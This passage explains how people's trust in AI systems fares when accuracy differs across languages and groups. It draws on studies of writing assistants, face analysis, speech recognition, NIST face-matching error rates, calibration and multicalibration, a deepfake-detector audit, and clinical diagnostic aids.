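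When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop less, even though the AI still predicted the easy crop as well as possible. Errors on the easy crop, however, could make people delegate the hard crop more. If participants had held one overall opinion of the AI, errors on either crop should have reduced delegation of the other. Perhaps those who saw it fail on the easy crop began to see it as a specialist in the hard one, or were more willing to delegate the hard crop because they were already handling the easy one themselves.

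The axiom applies only loosely to these results. It concerns gambles whose odds a person already has in mind, not how she should estimate those odds. Someone who sees an AI fail at B and lowers her estimate of its accuracy at A has changed her beliefs, and then chooses consistently with the new ones. Erlei and colleagues accept this in principle, since their version of the rule applies only if performance on B is uninformative about A. Whether that was true for participants depends on how closely they thought the AI's abilities were related, as with the grammar, travel and image questions. If they believed that the two abilities rise and fall together, that could justify delegating the easy crop less, but not delegating the hard one more.

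### One writing assistant in English and Spanish

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied the question using a more realistic task. They hired 32 bilingual people in writing-related occupations to each write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English one first and half the Spanish one first, with equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers in each group. Writers could earn a bonus of up to £10 if their advertisements were among the most persuasive.

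The assistant ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. It could rephrase text, continue a sentence, or draft new text on request. Drafting was the most popular feature. The researchers found in tests that the model followed instructions much better in English than in Spanish. They expected writers who began with Spanish to form a poor opinion of the assistant and carry that opinion over to English.

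The usage figures fit this prediction. Writers who began with English used the drafter 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who had already written in Spanish used it 10 times, or 64% less (p = 0.04). For the Spanish advertisements, writers who had already worked in English used the drafter more than those who began with Spanish (p = 0.017). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the writers violated choice independence.

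Both comparisons, however, are between the same two groups of 16 people. The group that began with English used the drafter more in both languages. This could happen if that group simply contained more people who like drafting with AI, even if nobody's experience in one language affected their behaviour in the other. Chance could easily produce such an imbalance in groups this small. In English, one group averaged 1.8 uses per writer and the other 0.6, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the gap. The Spanish result isn't independent support, because the same imbalance would produce it too.

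Another measure, the similarity between the finished advertisements and the AI's text, fits carryover somewhat better. English advertisements were 14.7% more similar to the AI's text when writers had begun with English, while for Spanish advertisements the two groups differed by only 1%. If one group had simply used AI less, its advertisements should have been less similar in both languages. But similarity is a rough measure of reliance, and the features other than the drafter showed no clear pattern.

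A better design would measure how much each writer uses the assistant before the experiment begins. It could also add a group that writes two English advertisements and compare the groups on their second advertisement. If the writers who had started in Spanish used the assistant less than those who had started in English, a general change between the first task and the second could not explain the difference. Including many more writers would also make it less likely that the groups differed by chance.

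In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the difference in use affected the quality of the work. They gave 720 people £1.50 each and asked them to read a text about the charity and split the money with it. The average donation was 72 pence. For both English and Spanish advertisements, donations did not differ between those written before and after the ones in the other language.

This result does not show that underusing an assistant is harmless. Donations barely depended on the text, and the charity's plain mission statement did about as well as the advertisements. Finding out what the writers lost, if anything, would require a task in which better writing made a measurable difference. They may also have lost time, which donations do not measure.

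### What uneven accuracy means for speakers of other languages

The gap between two languages depends heavily on the model and on the kind of work. Biswas and colleagues give these figures for English and Spanish:

| Model and test | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, exam questions in many subjects | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following a first instruction | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following a third instruction in the same conversation | 57% | 42% |
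| Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing | 51% | 54% |

They also cite a test in which Llama-2-7b could define only 42 of 100 Spanish words and use 3 of them correctly in context. Spanish is one of the languages with the most training data, so models of that period probably did worse in many other languages. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are better evidence of how much gaps can vary than of how large they are in 2026.

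A user has little to carry over if an assistant is almost equally good in both languages. If carryover between languages is as strong as it was between grammar, travel and image questions, a 32-point gap between languages, like Llama's on first instructions, would lower a user's expectations in the better language by roughly 3 to 10 points. By the same experiment's figures, even a 10-point drop would only reduce a 50% chance of delegating to about 45%. The effect of a 1.5-point gap, like GPT-4's, would be too small to notice.

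The harm would mainly affect people who use more than one language. Biswas and colleagues give the example of immigrants from eastern Europe who work in Germany. If they first try an assistant in a language it handles badly, they may not use it in German, where it would help them. The researchers acknowledge that a very large gap in performance might instead make it obvious that the assistant should be judged separately in each language.

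People who start with the assistant's stronger language face the opposite risk. Like the caseworker, they may expect the same quality in a language where it makes more mistakes.

Someone who uses an assistant in only one language can't carry over trust from another. Her experience in that language is the right evidence for her work, so if the assistant performs poorly in it, her low trust is well calibrated. She needs a better model, but the betting game suggests that her trust may take some time to rise after she gets one.

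Bilingual users know which language they are using and can make the same request in both to compare the answers. It is harder for users to compare how a system performs across subgroups, such as people with darker skin or a particular accent.

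## Face analysis and speech recognition: what overall accuracy hides

Developers often sum up a test in one figure, the system's overall accuracy. That figure can be true and still mislead everyone who uses the system. In an invented test, 90% of cases come from a large group, on which the system is right 96% of the time. The other 10% come from a small group, on which it is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is

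0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%

A user gets 96% accuracy if all their cases come from the large group, 60% if they all come from the small group, and 78% if they are split equally between the two. Only a user whose cases have the same mix as the test gets 92.4% overall, and even then the accuracy for each case is either 96% or 60%, depending on its group.

The overall figure also gives developers little reason to work on the small group. Raising its accuracy by 18 points, from 60% to 78%, would increase the overall figure by as much as a 2-point improvement on the large group.

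As with the Somali letters, users are slow to correct the mistake through experience. The small group makes up 10% of cases and the system gets 40% of those wrong, so 4% of all cases are errors on the small group. After 20 random cases, a user has a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of having seen no such error. She needs 74 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate accuracy on the small group to within about 10 points, she needs around 90 cases from that group, or some 900 random ones. It would be better to collect the system's errors and sort them by group, because the small group accounts for more than half of the errors despite being a tenth of the cases.

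### Which group does a case belong to?

To sort errors by group, the user has to know which groups matter. Every case belongs to many groups, and a system may have a different accuracy on each. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles the case more closely, but it contains fewer test cases, so its measured accuracy is less certain. A doctor who uses a diagnostic aid that is less accurate on dark skin faces this choice with every patient.

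In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed how much the choice can matter. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled.

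| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with the mix of an older test set | – | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

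The last row applies the same error rates to the mix of people in IJB-A, a US government test set in which 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. This change in mix alone would have made the overall error rates a third to a half as high.

Suppose someone wants to know how likely IBM's service was to mislabel a particular dark-skinned woman in the South African parliament. The error rate was 12.1% for all faces, 20.3% for women, 22.4% for darker-skinned people and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. For darker-skinned women in the South African parliament, it was 33.1%. Restricting the group to that parliament changes the estimate very little and reduces the sample from about 270 people to about 154, so they could reasonably use the rate for all darker-skinned women.

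The error rate for a broad group can also make a system look worse than it is for some members of that group. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those it mislabelled were women. Someone who applied that figure to darker-skinned men would have expected an error in about one case in six, when the true rate was less than one in a hundred.

Skin colour may not be the right basis for the groups. The South African photographs were consistent in lighting and pose, and all three services still did worst on darker-skinned women, so poor photographs cannot fully explain the results. But Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin colour may correlate with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. If hairstyle was the cause, for example, the services might have made few errors on darker-skinned women whose hairstyles were common in that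 data.

### Speech recognition in five American cities and towns

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, found a large difference between groups in speech systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and selected 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. They then compared the systems' transcripts with those of human experts, using the word error rate:

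(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

A transcript that replaces two words of a ten-word sentence and leaves out a third has an error rate of 0.3. The average error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate overall, with error rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with rates of 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

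If nine out of ten speakers in the test had been white, the average error rate would have been about 0.21, close to the rate for white speakers and far from the rate for Black speakers.

Race was only a rough predictor of the error rate for a given speaker. Koenecke and colleagues also compared interview locations. For a sample of the Black speakers' clips, they calculated the number of African American Vernacular English features per word, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor".

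| Place | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | White | 0.18 | not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | White | 0.15 | not counted |

The systems transcribed Black speakers in Rochester almost as accurately as white speakers in Sacramento. Dialect seems to predict errors better than race, but the sample included only 13 speakers from Rochester, so the result may not hold for the whole city. Pronunciation probably mattered more than grammar or vocabulary, because the accuracy gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases.

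People who dictate messages to their own phones see how well the system transcribes their own speech, just as people who use an assistant in only one language see how well it works in that language. Misplaced trust is a greater risk for people who rely on transcripts of others' speech, such as a doctor who reads colleagues' dictated notes. If the system transcribes most of those colleagues well, the doctor may also trust its transcripts of a colleague it transcribes badly.

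These error rates come from 2019 systems and those in *Gender Shades* from 2017 systems, so neither set is a reliable estimate for a product on sale in 2026.

### One threshold, many false match rates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, a different task from labelling a face male or female. The algorithm scores how similar the two faces are, and the system declares a match if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system declares a match.

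The best algorithms are now extremely good at finding a person who is in the database. Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports that current algorithms ranked the portrait first when he searched with later photographs, including one in full profile, though most of them failed with a few of his other photographs. Grother says face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new one is reasonably clear and has not been manipulated. His other caveats include demographic differences.

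Those differences are mainly in false matches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives figures for one algorithm on good-quality portraits, comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

- Polish men aged 20 to 35 had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000.
- Kenyan women aged 20 or younger had a rate of about 1 in 200.
- Nigerian women over 65 had a rate of about 1 in 72, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

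NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. All three groups therefore had higher false match rates than the overall figure. NIST's charts show far lower rates between people of different sexes or ages, so an average that includes such pairs can be lower than the rate for every group of similar people.

Error rates vary between groups much more for some algorithms than for others. When NIST tested searches of a large database, one algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to err, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Another algorithm's false alarm rate for any group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. In 2019,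 NIST had found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some developers have reduced the differences since then, so a buyer needs figures for each group from the specific algorithm being considered.

A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 sounds negligible, but a search compares one photograph with everybody in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

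1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

where N is the number of people it might be confused with. For small rates, this is roughly N times the rate. NIST gives a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. Its false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. For a woman who is not in the database, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.2 (0.18 by the exact formula). For a man it is 0.008, even though the database contains four times as many men.

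A thousand searches for each sex would produce about 208 false alarms, an overall rate of 10.4%. That is about half the rate for women and 13 times the rate for men.

### A match and an arrest

The probability that a police officer's match is the right person depends on how likely the offender is to be in the database, as well as on the false match rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the offender has a 30% chance of being in NIST's simplified database and that the system always finds people who are there. If it reports a match for a woman, the probability that she is the offender is, by Bayes' rule, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. For a man, the same calculation gives 98%, although the officer sees the same kind of alert.

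Many police searches use no threshold. According to NIST, such a system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces even when the person is not in the database, in which case all of them are wrong. In the example, the first face on the list would be the offender only 30% of the time, for both men and women. NIST also warns that the similarity score beside a face is not the probability of a match.

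Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face recognition match. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The police evidently inferred from the match that Woodruff was the suspect. The match supported only the weaker conclusion that her photograph resembled the suspect's, and the footage should have ruled her out.

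By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors. We cannot tell from a single arrest whether a higher false match rate for the person's group was to blame, because an algorithm with equal rates across groups would also sometimes pick out the wrong person. Asking a witness to confirm the match may do little to catch such errors, because the search chose a face that looks like the offender's, and the witness may well pick it out of a line-up for the same reason.

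Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to confront customers and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. A guard in one of those stores who judged the alerts by the system's record across the whole chain would have trusted them too much.

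### What people do with an accuracy figure

Users can learn about a model's accuracy from the figure its developer states and from the results they see themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested both in large randomised experiments with laypeople. They measured trust by ratings and reliance by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Stated and observed accuracy both had an effect, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people later observed.

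Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence in each prediction. Their 1,224 participants predicted the outcomes of real speed dates, following the same steps as in Lu and Yin's experiments on agreement, and also estimated the chance that each of the model's predictions was right. The researchers varied three things independently:

- They told participants that the model's accuracy on a large set of earlier cases was either 60% or 90%.
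- The model was right on either 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases, which participants learned only after finishing all 20.
- The model's confidence was either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

The stated accuracy had little effect during the first 20 cases. Among participants whose model was right on 55% of those cases, those told it was 90% accurate rated its predictions only 2.7 percentage points more likely to be correct than those told 60%. They also switched to the model's answer 5.5 points more often when they had initially disagreed with it. High model confidence raised participants' belief in the predictions by 7.2 points, but there was only weak evidence that it made them follow the model more.

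Participants then did another 20 cases, on which every model made the same predictions and was right 80% of the time. The accuracy they had observed now generally affected their reliance and their trust ratings more than the stated accuracy or the confidence did. Confidence still had the largest effect on how likely they thought the predictions were to be correct.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that giving so much weight to only 20 cases may be irrational. A model that is right 80% of the time will typically get from 13 to 19 out of 20 cases right, so a short record is an imprecise guide to its accuracy. The stated accuracy came from a large data set, and in this experiment the earlier cases and the new ones were all speed dates.

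Outside the laboratory, a user's own record of the system's errors can be more informative than a published accuracy figure, despite its small size, because it comes from her own mix of cases. The user in the invented test, for example, has equal numbers of cases from both groups and has read that the system is 92.4% accurate. If that figure applied to her cases, she would have a 6% chance of seeing four or more errors in the first 20. The system's true accuracy on her cases is 78%, so the chance is actually 67%. Seeing four errors would therefore give her good reason to doubt that the published figure applies to her work.

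She can only learn this if she finds out which answers were wrong. She also needs to know which cases they came from to learn where the errors are. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only the overall accuracy. A developer could also publish accuracy for each group.

### Why a confidence score does not settle it

Confidence might seem to avoid the reference-class problem, since the model gives a separate figure for each case. It is well calibrated if, among all the outputs with confidence p, a share p are right:

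P(right | confidence = p) = p

But a model can be well calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on each group. In the invented test, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 92.4% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but underconfident by 3.6 points on the large group and overconfident by 32.4 points on the small one.

The same can happen at a single level of confidence. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, 500 for each of two groups, and gets 450 right for the first group and 350 for the second. Overall, 80% of the answers are right, which matches the stated confidence, but the accuracy is 90% for the first group and 70% for the second. Someone who checks only the answers with confidence below 75% would accept all the answers for the second group, although she should have checked them because only 70% are right.

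Calibration within groups requires the confidence to be right for each group g separately:

P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p

A model can be calibrated within each group without being equally accurate on all of them. If it is right on 96% of one group and 60% of another, it can still be calibrated if its confidence scores are 96% for the first and 60% for the second. Users would then know which answers to check.

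In *Gender Shades*, the confidence scores from IBM's service were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and mostly between about 0.75 and 1 for darker-skinned women. The lower scores were a useful warning, but the service labelled only 65% of darker-skinned women correctly, so anyone who read the scores as probabilities would still have trusted it too much.

Calibration for several groups does not guarantee calibration where they overlap. In this invented example, every answer has a confidence of 80%, and each of the four inner cells contains the same number of people:

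| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 70% right | 90% right | 80% right |
| Lighter skin | 90% right | 70% right | 80% right |
| All | 80% right | 80% right | 80% right |

An auditor who checked women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people as four separate groups would find no fault, even though the system's confidence is off by 10 points for everyone.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is stricter. It requires approximate calibration for every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. The model in the table fails this condition if the collection includes darker-skinned women as a group. A developer can correct the model by finding a group and a confidence level at which the confidence doesn't match the results, adjusting the confidence for those cases, and searching again, since each correction can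 disturb another group's calibration.

Multicalibration makes a user's choice of reference class matter less, because the same confidence is approximately right for every group in the collection. It does not protect groups that the developer left out or could not identify from the data. Very small groups are also a problem, because a developer needs enough cases at each level of confidence to tell a real gap between confidence and accuracy from chance.

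### An audit of deepfake detectors

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Md Anas Biswas (2026) audited detectors that give the probability that an image of a face is fake. (This is not the Biswas who led the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions.) The audit found no reliable gaps in calibration between groups defined by gender, age, ethnicity or skin appearance, although an earlier version of the work had reported some.

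The earlier result came from a flaw in how the software measured calibration. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the outputs by score and divides them into bins of equal size. In each bin, it takes the gap between the average score and the share of images that are fake, and it averages these gaps. Suppose 83% of the images are fake and a detector scores every image 83%. The scores are useless for telling fakes from real images, but they are perfectly calibrated, so the error should be zero.

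Because all the scores are tied, however, sorting leaves the images in the order of the file. If the file lists all the real images first, nearly every bin is entirely real or entirely fake. The real bins have a gap of 83 points and the fake ones a gap of 17, for an average of

0.17 × 0.83 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.28

In one real case, the software reported an error of 0.268 when the correct value was 0.008. Biswas fixed this by putting tied images in random order. After that, every confidence interval for a gap between groups included zero, so the gaps that had been statistically significant no longer were.

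Despite this null result, the detectors may still have been better calibrated for some groups than for others. The audit covered 70 people, and many images of the same person add less information than images of different people. Dividing 70 people by gender, age or ethnicity leaves some groups small, so the audit could have missed a moderate gap. But there is no longer any evidence for the gaps first reported, and Biswas warns that other fairness audits may contain the same error.

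The difference was much larger between the programs that had made the fakes. Biswas adjusted one detector's scores using labelled images from six programs whose fakes it detected well, then applied the same adjustment to fakes from other programs. The detector's probabilities were wrong by about 3 points on average where it was good at telling fakes from real images, and by about 45 points where it did little better than guessing, or worse. About 100 labelled images from a new program were typically enough to reduce the error to 3 to 5 points.

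This detector's accuracy therefore varied most between fakes made by different programs, and a person looking at a suspicious video usually can't know which program made it.

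## Diagnosis with an AI that is less accurate for some patients

A doctor usually knows more about a case than someone watching a suspicious video. She can see that a patient has dark skin or is over 80, and she has the training to disagree with an AI system's suggestion. Clinicians should therefore be among the people best able to notice that a system is less accurate for some patients and allow for it. The studies that come closest to testing this used skin disease photographs and chest X-rays.

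### Skin disease on light and dark skin

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited physicians from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The physicians diagnosed skin diseases from 364 photographs, most of which showed one of eight diseases that often look different on light and dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, typically forms a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin (types 5 and 6 on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale).

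For each patient, the doctors saw one photograph and no medical history. They typed up to three possible diagnoses and then saw an AI system's suggestion if it differed from theirs. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. Afterwards they learned the right answer. Some doctors worked with a real neural network that was right on 47% of the images. Others worked with a simulated better version. To create it, the researchers corrected 65% of the network's mistakes at random, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The instructions said that the AI was not perfectly accurate but did not say how accurate it was.

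The table shows results for the eight main diseases with the weaker aid. A list counts as right if any diagnosis on it is right, including a suggestion the doctor added.

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, without help | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with help | 36% | 22% |
| List right, without help | 37% | 17% |
| List right, with help | 60% | 47% |

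The figures are low partly because the doctors had to name the disease from a single picture, without a list of options. Primary-care doctors using the stronger aid got their leading diagnosis right about 31% of the time, more often than dermatologists working without help.

Without help, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 5 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care doctors' were 3 points less accurate. The weaker aid widened the primary-care doctors' gap by another 5 points. The study found no significant evidence that the dermatologists' gap grew. Based on the sum of the published regression coefficients, their gap widened by about 1 point for leading diagnoses and narrowed by about 3 points for their lists.

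Patients with dark skin still benefited from the aid. Primary-care doctors' accuracy rose 9 points on average, so a 5-point difference between skin tones implies a gain of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin.

The aid was about equally accurate for dark and light skin. On the eight main diseases, the weaker version was right for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin, and the stronger version for 82% and 84%. The gap between patients must therefore have widened because of how primary-care doctors used the suggestions or which images the aid happened to get right.

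### Three reasons for unequal benefit

An aid can help one group of patients less than another for at least three reasons:

- Uniform trust: clinicians rely on the aid equally for everyone, although it is less accurate for some patients.
- Weaker checking: clinicians find it harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones for patients they know less well.
- Too little experience: clinicians would adjust their reliance if they saw enough patients from the group, but they see too few.

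A formula helps to separate them. Let h be the doctor's accuracy without help and m the accuracy of the aid. Let R be the share of right suggestions she accepts when her own diagnosis is wrong (her relative AI reliance), and W the share of wrong suggestions she accepts when her own diagnosis is right. If her errors and the aid's are independent, her accuracy with help is

h + (1 − h) m R − h (1 − m) W

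The second term counts the mistakes that the aid corrects, and the third counts the right diagnoses that it spoils. In an invented example, a doctor is right for 60% of patients with light skin and 50% of patients with dark skin:

| Patients | Aid's accuracy | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Doctor with help | Gap to light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 80% | 70% | 20% | 80% | – |
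| Dark skin, equally good aid, same reliance | 80% | 70% | 20% | 76% | 4 points |
| Dark skin, less accurate aid, same reliance | 50% | 70% | 20% | 62.5% | 17.5 points |
| Dark skin, equally good aid, weaker checking | 80% | 40% | 40% | 62% | 18 points |

Without help, the doctor's accuracy was 10 points lower on dark skin than on light skin. If the aid is equally accurate on both and she uses it the same way for everyone, the gap shrinks, because she makes more mistakes on dark skin and the aid has more to correct. The gap widens if she trusts the aid equally for everyone but it is less accurate on dark skin. It widens by almost the same amount if the aid is equally accurate on both but she checks it less carefully on dark skin, so a researcher who knew only her final accuracy could not tell which had happened.

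A doctor with too little experience would at first look like one who trusts the aid equally for all patients, and if few of her patients have dark skin, she could take a long time to adjust. She would do better to check the aid's suggestions more closely for these patients, or refer more of them to a specialist, than to ignore the aid. Even the 50% aid improves her accuracy, from 50% without it to 62.5% with it.

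To distinguish the reasons, a researcher needs to know how often clinicians accept right and wrong suggestions in each group of patients, and how this changes as they learn more outcomes:

| Reason | Acceptance of right and wrong suggestions | Effect of seeing more outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform trust | The same in both groups | None |
| Weaker checking | Less difference between right and wrong in the unfamiliar group | Small, unless diagnostic skill improves |
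| Too little experience | The same in both groups at first | Reliance begins to differ between groups |

### What the skin-disease results favour

The primary-care doctors' results are hard to explain if they trusted the aid equally on light and dark skin. The aid was equally accurate on both, so accepting its suggestions equally often should have narrowed the gap in the doctors' accuracy. Groh and colleagues suggest that the aid prompted these doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out because they knew too little about how those diseases look on dark skin. If so, the doctors were less able to check the aid's suggestions on dark skin.

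The problem seems somewhat different in the doctors' lists. The researchers still counted a right list as right if a doctor added a wrong suggestion to it, so the aid could only raise this kind of accuracy. But the gap in primary-care doctors' lists grew by about 5 points, so they added fewer right suggestions per image of dark skin than per image of light skin. They probably had at least as many chances to add them, since they missed more diseases on dark skin and the aid was just as accurate there. They seem to have rejected good advice more often for patients with dark skin, which is under-reliance. If they had instead been less able to rule out the aid's suggestions for these patients, they should have added more of them, both right and wrong.

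This evidence is weak. The change in the lists was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the argument fails if the aid tended to be right about the same images of dark skin that the doctors got right. Some overlap is likely, because both the aid and the doctors did best on classic presentations of a disease.

The experiment was too short to show whether experience would have helped, because the main analysis covers only nine images per doctor, of which about three showed dark skin. But the doctors did learn something about the aid as a whole. Both versions of the aid made the same suggestions on 236 images. Dermatologists changed their diagnoses on 40% of these images with the weaker version and 47% with the stronger one, and primary-care doctors on 54% and 61%. The difference must come from what the doctors had seen the aid do on other images, so their trust carried over in a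 sensible direction, but the effect was small.

Primary-care doctors seemed partly aware that they were less reliable on dark skin, since they were 4.4 points more likely to refer those patients to a dermatologist. Those who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before receiving any help. This shows that familiarity affects diagnostic skill, but it doesn't show how familiarity affects the use of an aid.

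The position of one button had larger effects than skin tone. When the button for changing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, dermatologists' leading diagnoses with the AI's help were 12 percentage points less accurate, and those of primary-care doctors were 7 points less accurate. A gap of a few points in an experiment like this could therefore be quite different with another design.

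### Models that were wrong about certain patients

Other medical aids have been less consistent across patients. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, found that leading dermatology models of the time did much worse on a varied set of images than in their original tests, partly because the set included more dark skin and more uncommon diseases. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that when a dermatologist evaluated the model SkinGPT-4, its diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

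Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how clinicians use a strongly biased model. In the experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination of them. Each clinician read nine case descriptions based on real patients, according to The Hospitalist. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that six of the nine came with a model's ratings of how likely each disease was, and that the model was biased in three of those six. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older.

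About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an X-ray with colour marking the areas that had most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians who understood this could have recognised the bias and disregarded the rating.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians were about 73% accurate without help. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the heatmaps did not restore it.

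By these figures, a model that misleads clinicians on 10% of patients would still raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), even though accuracy for those patients would fall by 11.3 points. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would not see a drop unless the affected group made up more than about a fifth of its patients.

### Why the heatmaps did not help

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. With the age bias, she must notice that the coloured area is bone, realise that bone density can indicate age, and conclude that the model is basing its rating on the patient's age instead of the lungs. The heatmap shows her only the location, not whether the model treated that area as a sign of pneumonia or would have given a younger patient with the same lungs a lower rating.

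Bias is also a pattern across patients, but a clinician sees one patient at a time. A high pneumonia rating for an 82-year-old is suspicious only when every patient of that age gets one, and three biased cases give a clinician little chance to notice this.

Heatmaps may also be less accurate for some patients. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* tested whether heatmaps highlight the areas that affect a dermatology model's output. Their accuracy differed between skin tones for some combinations of model and accuracy measure but not others.

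Few researchers have checked whether clinicians can use such explanations safely. Of the 20 studies of bedside imaging in the review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, two showed explanations to users and none tested whether users understood them. A broader review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that explanations improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Only six studies measured effects on safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect.

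### Reliance by patient group in newer studies

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 153 primary-care doctors a more accurate model. The researchers had trained it to perform similarly on light and dark skin, though its accuracy still differed by 5.6 points. Each doctor diagnosed 12 cases, on which the model was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% with it. The gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −1.8 to 7.6 points, so the gap may not have changed.

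Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, connect this result to the earlier experiment. They report that the primary-care doctors' gap grew with the 47% aid but shrank with the 84% aid. They suggest that doctors adopt more wrong suggestions from a weak aid, especially in harder cases such as those involving dark skin. This is plausible because weak checking does more harm when more of the advice is wrong.

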